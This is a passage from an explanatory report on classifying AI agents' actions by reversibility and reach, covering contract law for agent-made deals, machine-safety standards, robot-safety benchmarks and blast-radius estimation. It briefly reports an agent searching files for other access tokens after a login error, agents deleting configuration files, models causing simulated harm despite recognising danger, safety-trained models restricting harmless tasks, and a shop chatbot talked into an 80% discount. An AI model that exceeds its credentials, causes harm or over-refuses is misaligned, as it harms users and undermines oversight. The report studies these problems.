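That doesn't free the company from agreements made through its tool. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes an example from the Restatement in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills the owner. When the dog starts fetching beer without being told to, the owner has to pay for that beer too.

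Calling the agent a tool may even leave the company with fewer defences. An employer normally isn't bound by an employee who has neither actual nor apparent authority, but a company can't argue that a tool exceeded its authority, because a tool has none. DeMott thinks courts could still use apparent authority to protect outsiders, who can't know what instructions an AI agent has received. Mik doubts they need to, because a tool's user is responsible for it anyway, and a customer may not see a company's bot as separate from the company. Either way, a private instruction such as "never sign up for more than a year" gives the company little protection against a supplier who didn't know about it. A court could still hold the company to the deal, even though the agent's reply would be a clear overreach on the authorisation view.

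### Statutes on contracts made by software

US law has accepted contracts made by software for a quarter of a century. Every state except New York has enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Section 14, codified in Minnesota as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. E-SIGN leaves other law to decide when an action is attributable.

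Section 10 of UETA, its rule on errors, offers limited help to the office agent's company. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. A man who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering bot can escape the order if the bot gave him no chance to correct the error. He also has to tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. If his own agent types 100, this protection doesn't cover him because he didn't make the mistake. Section 10 leaves most other errors to the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract.

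The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted in July 2024, addresses the agent's own errors more directly. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have no agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

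Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers a way to escape a surprising outcome. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

An example in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, based on a social media post, shows how hard the conditions could be to apply. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small UK shop's chatbot to increase a discount until it issued a code for 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. The second condition looks easy to meet, because a customer who had to press for an hour can hardly think that the shop expected to give such a discount. The first is harder, because a shop that lets a chatbot create discount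 codes could arguably have foreseen that somebody would try this.

EU law gives consumers a simpler remedy. Someone who buys goods online from a business can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online withdrawal function. In the EU, the man whose agent bought the wrong lens could therefore usually return it, however he paid. But the right doesn't cover some purchases, such as hotel rooms for fixed dates, or any purchases by businesses.

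A US federal appeals court has also treated an agent's acts as its user's. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI agent from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed Amazon's computers. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case was about computer-access laws, so it doesn't settle who is party to a contract an agent makes.

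It is also unclear which terms an agent has accepted. Patel's *Contracting by agent* lists this as an open question, along with what counts as acceptance and when the contract forms. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) notes that an online seller's terms apply only if the seller did enough to bring them to the buyer's attention beforehand. If an agent reads the terms and accepts them without showing them to its user, a court has to decide whether the agent's reading counts. It would count if AI systems were legal agents, since the law generally treats principals as knowing the important facts their agents know. DeMott warns that this rule could make a company responsible for knowing everything relevant that its AI had processed.

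### Moffatt v. Air Canada and Quoine v. B2C2

Two disputes show how automated statements and trades can create obligations. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount.

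In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission." It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

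A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case on careless misstatement, not contract, although the damages gave Moffatt roughly the discount the chatbot had described. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, and Low (2024), a legal scholar, asked on a mailing list whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. The tribunal also had no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on agents that negotiate or accept terms.

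*Quoine v. B2C2* concerned trades made by software on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and supplied most of its orders through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to the outside prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then classified two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as unable to cover their loans. It bought ether for them at the best available price, which was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed that price as a fallback for when the market was empty.

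B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the 13 trades the next day and restored the earlier balances. This was a perfect undo in the planning sense, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) that the reversal breached the contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel the trades on its own. A transaction therefore isn't restorable just because a company can edit its own records, since the company may have no right to do so.

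Quoine also argued that the two customers had traded by mistake. The court considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew between writing it and the trades. The mistake would have mattered if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and had set out to exploit this. The court found no such mistake or exploitation. It also declined to ask whether the parties would still have agreed if they had met face to face, because they had chosen to trade without a final human check.

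One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He gave more weight to what a reasonable trader would have recognised on seeing such prices, an approach to mistake that Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) contrasts with the majority's.

The majority's test fits a language model badly. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its programmer's knowledge was a fair substitute for a trader's. Nobody programmed the office agent to write "Agreed, thank you" to a particular supplier. When drafting its model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind should count, but left the question to judges.

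### Five ways out of a legal act

A developer who wants to put these acts into tiers can sort them by how the principal could get out of them.

| Way out | Example | Limit | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it | The agent quotes a customer a price. | The customer's acceptance | Restorable until then |
| Cancel within a period set by law | A consumer's agent buys a lens from an EU shop. | Usually 14 days after delivery | Compensable, since the buyer may have to pay for the return |
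| Rescind for mistake | The agent accepts a price with an obvious misplaced decimal point. | The other side has to agree, or a court has to find that the mistake qualifies | Costly to reverse |
| Leave and pay damages | The agent commits the company to a two-year supply contract. | The other side's provable loss | Compensable if the loss has a known limit |
| None | The agent lets the deadline for an appeal pass, or files a false sworn statement. | None | Irreversible |

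Revoking the offer, the first way out, may not work. German law normally holds people to an offer for a reasonable time unless they have made clear that it isn't binding. Even where people can freely revoke an offer, a customer's agent may accept it within seconds, leaving little time to do so.

In the last row, Hsu and colleagues put suspicious-activity reports, tax returns and formal attestations in the same irreversible tier. A company can usually amend a tax return, so that tier is too severe for many honest errors in one. The tier fits a sworn statement better, because a correction leaves the original in the record, where an opponent can quote it.

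Sorting tool calls also does not catch harm from inaction, such as a missed deadline. Suppose the office agent reads a notice that the company has 30 days to appeal a fine, files it under "Post" and does nothing more. Its only actions are a read and a harmless change to a folder, so the classifier has no call to stop on the thirtieth day. Companies need a separate control for this, such as a calendar that a person checks.

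### The supplier's terms

Suppose the manager finds the agent's reply to the cleaning supplier the next morning, and the company already has a supplier it likes.

The company can no longer withdraw its acceptance. Under UETA, an email generally counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has read it. As a business, the company has no 14-day right to cancel. A claim of mistake is unlikely to help, because the terms were clear and the agent made a poor choice. Article 8 would probably not help either, since €400 a month is an ordinary price and the supplier had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

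The manager can ask the supplier to forget the deal, and many suppliers would agree to keep a possible customer. If this one refuses, the company can break the contract and pay damages. In English and US law, these normally aim to put the supplier where it would have been if the company had kept its word. If each month's products would have cost the supplier €300 to provide, it has lost a profit of €100 a month:

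24 × (€400 − €300) = €2,400

Compensation costs a quarter of the contract's value. The supplier may have to accept less if it could reasonably have avoided some of the loss. In some other countries, including Germany, the supplier could in principle insist that the deal be carried out.

On these facts, the reply is compensable. But suppose the attached terms also make the company pay, without a cap, for any third-party claim against the supplier. The cost of getting out then has no known limit, so the same reply becomes costly to reverse. A classifier has to read the attachment to tell the two cases apart, because the tool's name, the recipient and the words "Agreed, thank you" are the same in both.

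The company could also have changed the tier in advance by telling its suppliers that only a named manager can accept terms. A supplier would then find it hard to claim that it reasonably believed the agent could accept them. Article 7 supports this approach because it gives priority to the parties' own procedure. The agent could also have replied, "This looks fine, subject to contract." In English law, the words "subject to contract" normally prevent a binding agreement until both sides sign a formal document.

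### Apologies, accusations and dismissals

Some messages commit the company socially even if nobody could sue over them. The philosopher J. L. Austin called statements such as "I promise" and "I apologise" performative, because saying the words performs the act. Retracting such a statement is a second act that doesn't remove the first.

How much a retraction can achieve depends on what is being retracted. Only the person who received a promise can release the company from it. An unnecessary apology usually does little harm, and in England the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, but taking it back could offend the customer more than never having apologised. A dismissal is harder still to take back. In English law, an employer generally can't withdraw a clear notice unless the employee agrees, and an employee who agrees still knows that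 the company was ready to let them go.

False accusations last because people go on using information they know to be wrong. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. If the office agent tells a team that a colleague has falsified expenses, the accusation may likewise still affect how the team sees the colleague, even if it is corrected an hour later. On a public page, the accusation may also reach people who never see the correction.

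Research on trust is more encouraging about honest errors. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed people a job interview in which the candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of deliberate wrongdoing. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, used a repeated game with money at stake. Players regained trust in a partner who had let them down and then behaved well for several rounds, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them.

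These experiments involved strangers and small stakes, and none of the wrongdoers was an AI agent. They suggest that a company can make up for a wrong delivery date with an apology and a correct delivery, but that a promise that looks like a lie is harder to repair. Explaining that software sent the message might persuade a customer that the company was careless rather than dishonest. But it could make things worse for a dismissed employee, who would learn that nobody read the dismissal before it went out.

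### Whether commitments need their own tier

One view is that legal and social commitments deserve their own tier. They create a duty or change a relationship without altering any data that a backup could restore, and the remedy often depends on another person's consent or forgiveness. The twelve tiers for financial services come close, with separate tiers for external communication and regulatory filings, but they sort actions by audience and type of document. An appointment reminder to a customer would count as external communication, while dismissing an employee wouldn't because it is internal.

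The opposing view is that commitments are compensable like other mistakes. Zhai and colleagues' treatment of sent emails supports this view, and so does the €2,400 exit from the supply contract. Most commitments an office makes are also small. If the agent promises that someone will call back by noon and nobody does, an apology at one o'clock is usually enough. A tier that required approval for every such promise would waste people's time.

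The second view is closer to right about tiers, because a commitment isn't a degree of reversibility. It can be anywhere from restorable to irreversible, depending on its terms and who received it. The first view is right that developers have to look for commitments separately, since the tool, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data don't reveal them. A scheme can meet both concerns by checking whether a message accepts, promises, accuses, dismisses or swears to something, then assigning a tier based on how that could be undone. The check will sometimes miss a commitment, because "Sounds good, go ahead" can accept an offer without using any legal word. Companies whose agents write to suppliers, employees or courts therefore have reason to treat unclear replies to those people as commitments, while still letting the agent handle routine promises to call back.

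## Physical harm: ranking by severity or by reversibility

Money or an apology can settle most of the office agent's mistakes, but neither can undo a physical injury such as a lost finger. When an agent moves a robot arm, a car or laboratory equipment, ranking by severity and ranking by reversibility can put the same action in different tiers. If a robot drops a cheap glass, the damage is irreversible but trivial. Leaving a bottle of tablets beside a toddler is dangerous, even though anyone could reverse it in a second until the child opens the bottle.

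### The ISO 13849-1 risk graph

Machine designers combined the two factors long before language models controlled robots. ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for the parts of a control system that protect people, such as a light barrier that stops an arm when someone reaches in. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* lists three factors that designers rate for each hazard:

- Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
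- Exposure is F1 if people are rarely or briefly near the hazard and F2 if they are there often or for long.
- Avoidance is P1 if people can escape the harm under specific conditions and P2 if they scarcely can.

A branching diagram, the risk graph, turns the three ratings into a required performance level from a (low risk) to e (high risk).

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
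|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | a | b |
| S1 | F2 | b | c |
| S2 | F1 | c | d |
| S2 | F2 | d | e |

The level sets how reliable the protection has to be, not who must approve a movement. The light barrier may average almost one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours at level a, but must average less than one per 10 million hours at level e.

Going from slight injury (S1) to serious injury (S2) raises the level by two steps, while exposure and avoidance can each raise it by one. Severity therefore counts as much as the other two factors together, and they can offset it. A slight injury that people often risk and can scarcely avoid gets level c, the same as a serious injury that they seldom risk and can avoid.

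The severity rating includes reversibility, meaning whether the injury heals, not whether the machine's movement can be undone. The definitions group slight injuries with those that heal and serious injuries with those that don't, much as Dayos's tiers for IT requests group severe actions with those that are hard to reverse. A broken leg is serious but usually heals, so the designer has to decide whether to give more weight to its seriousness or its reversibility.

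The graph also differs from a ranking by expected damage. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) from DGUV, the German accident insurers, the current edition treats the hazardous event as certain by default. A designer who can justify a low probability in writing may lower the level by one step. That default suits AI agents, since nobody has reliable figures for how often they move dangerously. The graph is guidance, and a standard for a particular kind of machine can set the level instead.

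### A gripper near a hand and a spilled liquid

Suppose the office agent also controls a robot arm in the staff kitchen. To rate avoidance, the designer grades five factors that Pilz sets out. Each can get an A or a B, and three of them can also get a C. One C or three Bs give a rating of P2.

The arm hands someone a cup. Its users are laypeople (B), it moves at medium speed (B), and handing things over is a fairly complex operation (B). People can usually see the gripper coming (A) and pull their hand away (A). Three Bs give P2, and people stand near the arm all day, so exposure is F2. A padded gripper that can only pinch is S1. Together, S1, F2 and P2 give level c. If the arm moved slowly, there would be only two Bs, and the designer could choose P1 or P2.

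If the arm spills freshly boiled tea on someone, the burn can leave permanent scars (S2). The arm serves tea only a few times a day (F1), but nobody can avoid tea that is already falling, so avoidability is rated C, which gives P2.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The padded gripper closes near a hand | S1 | F2 | P2 | c |
| The gripper passes near a hand while holding a bread knife | S2 | F2 | P2 | e |
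| Boiling tea spills on someone's arm | S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| Cold water spills over a laptop | No injury | – | – | None |

The first two events could come from the same tool call with the same coordinates. They differ only in what the gripper is holding, so neither a label on the "move arm" tool nor a rule based on the call's arguments would be enough to distinguish them.

The laptop has no level because the graph covers only harm to people. If the laptop held the only copy of the customer database, a scheme based on reversibility would put the spill in its highest tier. Reversibility is a good test for property, where the company can ask whether it can replace the object and at what cost, but a poor first test for injuries, because it would rank a broken glass above a painful burn that heals in a month.

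### Road vehicles and the 2025 robot standard

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades injuries mainly by their threat to life. S0 means no injuries, and S1 means light or moderate ones. S2 covers severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 covers injuries they may not survive. Designers combine the severity class with exposure and controllability, the chance that a driver or someone else can prevent the harm. The result is one of four integrity levels, from A to D, or none if ordinary quality management is enough.

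These classes do not depend on whether an injury heals. A lost finger is permanent but rarely threatens life, so it can rank below a punctured lung that heals completely. Under ISO 13849-1, the finger would clearly be S2. Both standards can lower a rating if there is a chance to avoid the harm beforehand, but neither lowers it because someone could move the machine back afterwards. Someone may be able to undo a software mistake after it happens, but the most useful time to intervene with a gripper or a car is before contact.

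The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, replaces the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications", according to IDEC, which sells safety components. Safety therefore depends more on the task, and a robot no longer counts as safe to work beside just because its maker sells it for that purpose. The change resembles the argument for classifying an agent's calls instead of its tools, although an engineer still assesses the application in advance, not each movement. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the revision also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, sets a maximum-force test for Class I robots, and includes new cybersecurity requirements.

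### Why a reverse movement is not an undo

A robot arm's software can record every position and play the movement backwards, which returns the arm to its starting position but does not repair an egg it crushed. Under the planning definition, closing and opening a gripper are inverse actions only if the description of the world leaves out whatever is between the fingers.

Agents that control laboratory equipment also can't always undo an action by reversing it. If an agent adds acid to the wrong flask, drawing out the same volume removes some of the mixture, not just the acid, and the reaction may already have finished. The chemist can start again if there is a fresh sample, but a rare sample from a patient may be irreplaceable, even though the pump movements are identical in both cases.

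Some physical actions are easy to undo, such as putting a book on the wrong shelf. Waghmare and Sufi place every change of physical state in R3, their second-highest tier, which would protect the toddler but would also make a robot ask before it moved a cup. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction by letting a robot recover from a failure by itself only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a feasible remedy. The remedy must not cause further harm, and the robot must check that it worked before carrying on.

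### When stopping is dangerous

Blocking a software call usually leaves things as they were. For example, a database stays intact while a manager reviews the agent's request to delete it. But a physical system can keep moving, falling or heating up during the review.

A humanoid robot is the clearest example. Cutting power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a walking humanoid will fall, possibly doing more damage than the hazard that prompted the stop. MIT Technology Review reports that an IEEE study group on humanoids identified physical stability as the main safety problem. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026 and does not cover robots in homes.

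A car that stops in a lane of traffic may be hit from behind, but moving it can be worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. In a laboratory, switching off the cooling or the stirrer can make a heat-producing reaction run out of control.

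A developer therefore can't assume that stopping is always possible and harmless. Asking for approval isn't always safe either, because the machine has to do something while it waits. The remedy is to choose a safe state for each machine in advance, such as crouching before the motors switch off or keeping the cooling on. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 already requires designers to specify how a machine behaves when it loses power.

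A robot can halt without cutting power. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robot-planning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear. But a robot that stops near people can't help someone out of a chair. In Tech Briefs, a speaker named Wise makes the similar point that the main value of humanoids is that they touch things.

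### Whether models recognise physical danger

A tier that depends on severity is useful only if a person or model can judge severity before the robot moves. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether models can do this with ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety questions based partly on US hospital injury reports. In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and predict how a proposed action would change the risk.

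The three strongest models of September 2025 correctly identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, and correctly judged whether it was highly severe 88.7% of the time. They did worse at predicting an action's consequences, which are the judgements a developer assigning tiers needs most. The best scores were 74% for the action's effect on the risk and 66% for the severity of the injury after the action.

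The models also had trouble applying a robot's limits to a picture. They were given a limit, such as each arm being able to lift 10 kg, and had to point to the objects they could safely handle. They pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. One of Google's robotics models had a lower rate than any of them after training on only 200 examples, so this weakness may not last.

Newer models recognise most household dangers when asked, but often ignore them when controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in 91 simulated scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the user asks the robot to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. Each model received three versions of every instruction and controlled a robot arm through commands such as "pick" and "place". In a separate test, each model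 saw the same scenes and only had to say whether the instruction was risky.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

Across all twelve models, 37.4% of runs ended in harm. A run counted as harmful if the simulation reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner; a fire did not have to follow. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the harm rate to 30.4%. The models had little time to reason, but asking them for a short explanation before each action made almost no difference.

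Of the hazard types, the models did worst on poisoning, causing harm in 61.1% of runs and refusing in only 6.7%. These tasks involved putting a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The robot could pick the bottle up again, so every one of these actions would pass a test of whether the robot can reverse its own movement, even though the injury could be fatal.

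A low accident rate may mean only that a robot is clumsy, because harm can increase with skill. Chang and colleagues also tested models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of runs. After training on demonstrations that contained no hazards, it completed more harmless tasks but caused harm in 34.6% of runs. *HazardArena* (2026) found the same pattern and calls it hazard amplification.

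### Whether models know when a robot can recover

Judging reversibility is difficult too. Cui and colleagues tested models' ability to do this with 540 tasks. In each task, a model saw a series of frames from a generated video and chose one of six responses, including recovering without help and calling a person.

| Model | Called a person when the robot could recover | Tried to recover when a person was needed |
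|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 55.6% | 0.0% |

The first column shows over-rating and the second under-rating. Claude mostly over-rated, which is the safer mistake, while the larger Qwen model almost always kept control. Safety training stopped the smaller Qwen model from under-rating, but made it ask for help in more than half of the cases it could have handled. The trained model also restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks in these sequences. Asking for help this often could lead to approval fatigue.

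Good judgement doesn't guarantee safe movement either. *LEASH* (2026) reports that its safety method reduced GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation from 11.23% to zero. On a physical robot, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, though a model with a true harm rate of 10% would still have about a one-in-four chance of the same result. Even with the method, Grok 4.7 caused harm in 38.46% of its runs on the robot, partly through unstable motion, which assigning a tier to the decision can't prevent.

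### Fixed hazard analysis and open-ended instructions

Conventional hazard analysis relies on the designer knowing the task. An arm that packs boxes repeats a few movements, so an engineer can rate each one in advance. A household robot may receive an instruction as broad as "tidy the kitchen". With 50 objects and 40 places to put them, there are 2,000 possible placements to rate, and pets, children and lit burners add more cases.

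*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is hard to list all the common-sense rules a robot needs, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. George Pappas, quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto a hand. IDEC reports that the list of hazards in ISO 10218 has grown from three pages to eight, but even a longer list can't contain every combination like these.

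Chang and colleagues took most of their hazards from housing and child-safety standards, which already listed fire, burns, electric shock and poisoning. Nobody foresaw the particular instruction in the particular room, but a fixed limit works without that foresight. If a robot arm in a kitchen can't move fast or press hard, its blows will be mild whatever the user asks for. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protections of this kind, such as zones around people that an arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake, because they still work when the model is wrong.

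Such limits can't stop the arm from placing tablets beside a toddler, which takes hardly any force. Preventing that requires a person or system that understands the scene, and models are not yet reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Sermanet and colleagues gave models written rules of conduct, and with the best set of rules, the answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time on their benchmark. The benchmark questions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate in a real kitchen could be much lower, but nobody has shown that it approaches what ISO 13849-1 requires of a light barrier. DGUV notes that the standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. *ARC* (2026) adds that a good benchmark result doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

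The standards also leave gaps where agents are likely to work. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, excludes places open to the public and dangerous loads such as acids, according to ISO (2025). The draft for self-balancing robots also excludes such loads, so neither would cover a humanoid carrying acid across a laboratory. For robots in homes, IEEE Spectrum (2026) reports that the planned revision of ISO 13482 covers hazard identification and risk assessment but proposes no limits or test methods.

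The safest approach for a developer is to rate the worst plausible injury first, considering what the robot is holding and who could later reach what it leaves behind. If that injury is serious, the tier shouldn't drop just because the robot can easily reverse its movement. If no one could be hurt, the tier can depend on reversibility, and the robot can put the book back on its shelf without asking. Slight injuries belong in between. A bruise heals on its own, but ISO 13849-1 still requires protection against it, and a person who gets pinched every day has good reason to want the robot to ask first.

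## Whether an action's reach can be estimated before it runs

Every scheme that uses blast radius, including a ranking by expected damage, needs a way to estimate it before the action runs. This is harder for software than for a robot arm. An engineer can usually see who is standing near the arm, but a change to one record can affect programs and people that don't appear in the call.

Suppose the manager asks the office agent to delete web shop products that nobody has bought for two years. Four common methods each give a different estimate of how far the deletion could reach.

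| Method | What it measures | Result for this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Count the targets | Records that the arguments select | 120 products |
| List the permissions | Everything the agent's credentials could change | 9,000 products and 40,000 customer records |
| Follow the dependencies | Systems that rely on those records | The shop, the invoicing program and a supplier's stock feed |
| Score past or simulated damage | What happened after similar changes | One of 20 earlier clean-ups took the shop offline for an hour |

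### Counting targets and listing permissions

Counting the items an action would affect is the simplest method, and for a database it can be exact. Before deleting records, the software can run a read-only query with the same search condition, count the matches, and show them to the user as a preview. Other targets take more work to count. For example, an email to "all staff" has a single address but might reach 300 people. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, the scoring software can read an email's recipients from the tool call, but it has to look up a calendar event if the call gives only the event's identifier.

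Counting an action's targets also treats them all alike. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an agent that corrupted a single settings file while installing a tool server, then deleted the file, losing every server's configuration and access tokens. For this reason, *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives separate scores to what an action touches directly and what depends on it.

If an agent runs a script, the arguments may not list the items it will affect, so there may be nothing to count in advance. Nor can the script be assumed to affect only the project folder. Of the 207 file incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% involved harm outside the project, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents act outside the project.

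Listing an agent's permissions gives an upper limit on an action's reach. If the agent's credentials can't open the payroll system, a mistaken argument in a tool call can't change a salary. But the limit holds only for the credentials the agent uses. Anthropic records a case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. There is also no complete list of what an agent could affect if it can click anything in a web browser.

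For a single call, the upper limit is usually too high to be useful, because it is the same whether the agent looks up one price or deletes the whole product table. Adding up the weights of an agent's tools can also mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a read-only tool for internal data a weight of 0.5 and a tool for irreversible changes a weight of 5. A simple sum would give an agent with 40 of these read-only tools a score of 20, the same as an agent with four tools that can send wire transfers or execute trades. The paper rejects the simple sum for this reason and bounds the total.

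### GuardedAct and the dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which systems rely on which. If a shop's checkout page gets its prices from a price service, restarting the price service can break the checkout, but restarting the checkout has little effect on the price service. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* explains that failures spread in the opposite direction to requests because a slow service holds up the programs that call it.

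Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use such a graph to check repairs before they run. Their system, GuardedAct, lets a language model propose five kinds of repair to a failing web application, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. It tries each proposal on a simplified replica of the application, then calculates

B(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

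The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the one that action *a* targets. The weight *w* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that the action degrades the service. In practice, *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute when the service is much slower or produces many more errors than before.

Suppose restarting the price service affects three others:

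| Service | Traffic weight | Probability of degradation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Search | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Reviews | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.34 |

The reviews page is almost certain to be affected but contributes least to the score because few people use it. Traffic is an imperfect measure of importance, since a payroll service that runs once a month would also get a low weight. If the graph leaves out the link to search, the score falls to 0.19 with no sign that anything is missing.

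GuardedAct labels the score of 0.34 low, medium or high by comparing it with scores from 50 past incidents. The cut-offs are the 33rd and 66th percentiles, so about a third of the past scores fall into each group. The labels are therefore relative, and if all 50 incidents had involved drastic repairs, about a third of those repairs would still count as low-risk.

The final decision depends on a second number, which combines reach with reversibility:

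rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is a fixed score for how easily someone can undo that kind of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. B_max is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the current incident. GuardedAct runs a repair unattended if the result is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person.

Under this formula, a repair's rollback confidence depends on which other repairs the model proposes. If the restart above has the largest reach of the proposed repairs, its confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, so a person has to approve it. If the model also proposes a repair with a reach of 0.90, the restart's confidence rises to 1 − (0.34 / 0.90) × 0.9 = 0.66, and it runs unattended even though its own reach hasn't changed. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so at the default threshold it always runs, however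 many services it affects. Replacing B_max with a fixed value would stop other proposals from changing a repair's confidence, but configuration rollbacks would still always run at the default threshold.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components. They introduced five faults, including a memory leak and a wrong setting, and ran 100 trials of each.

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services damaged by the repair | Repairs sent to a person |
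|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rule for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five kinds of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

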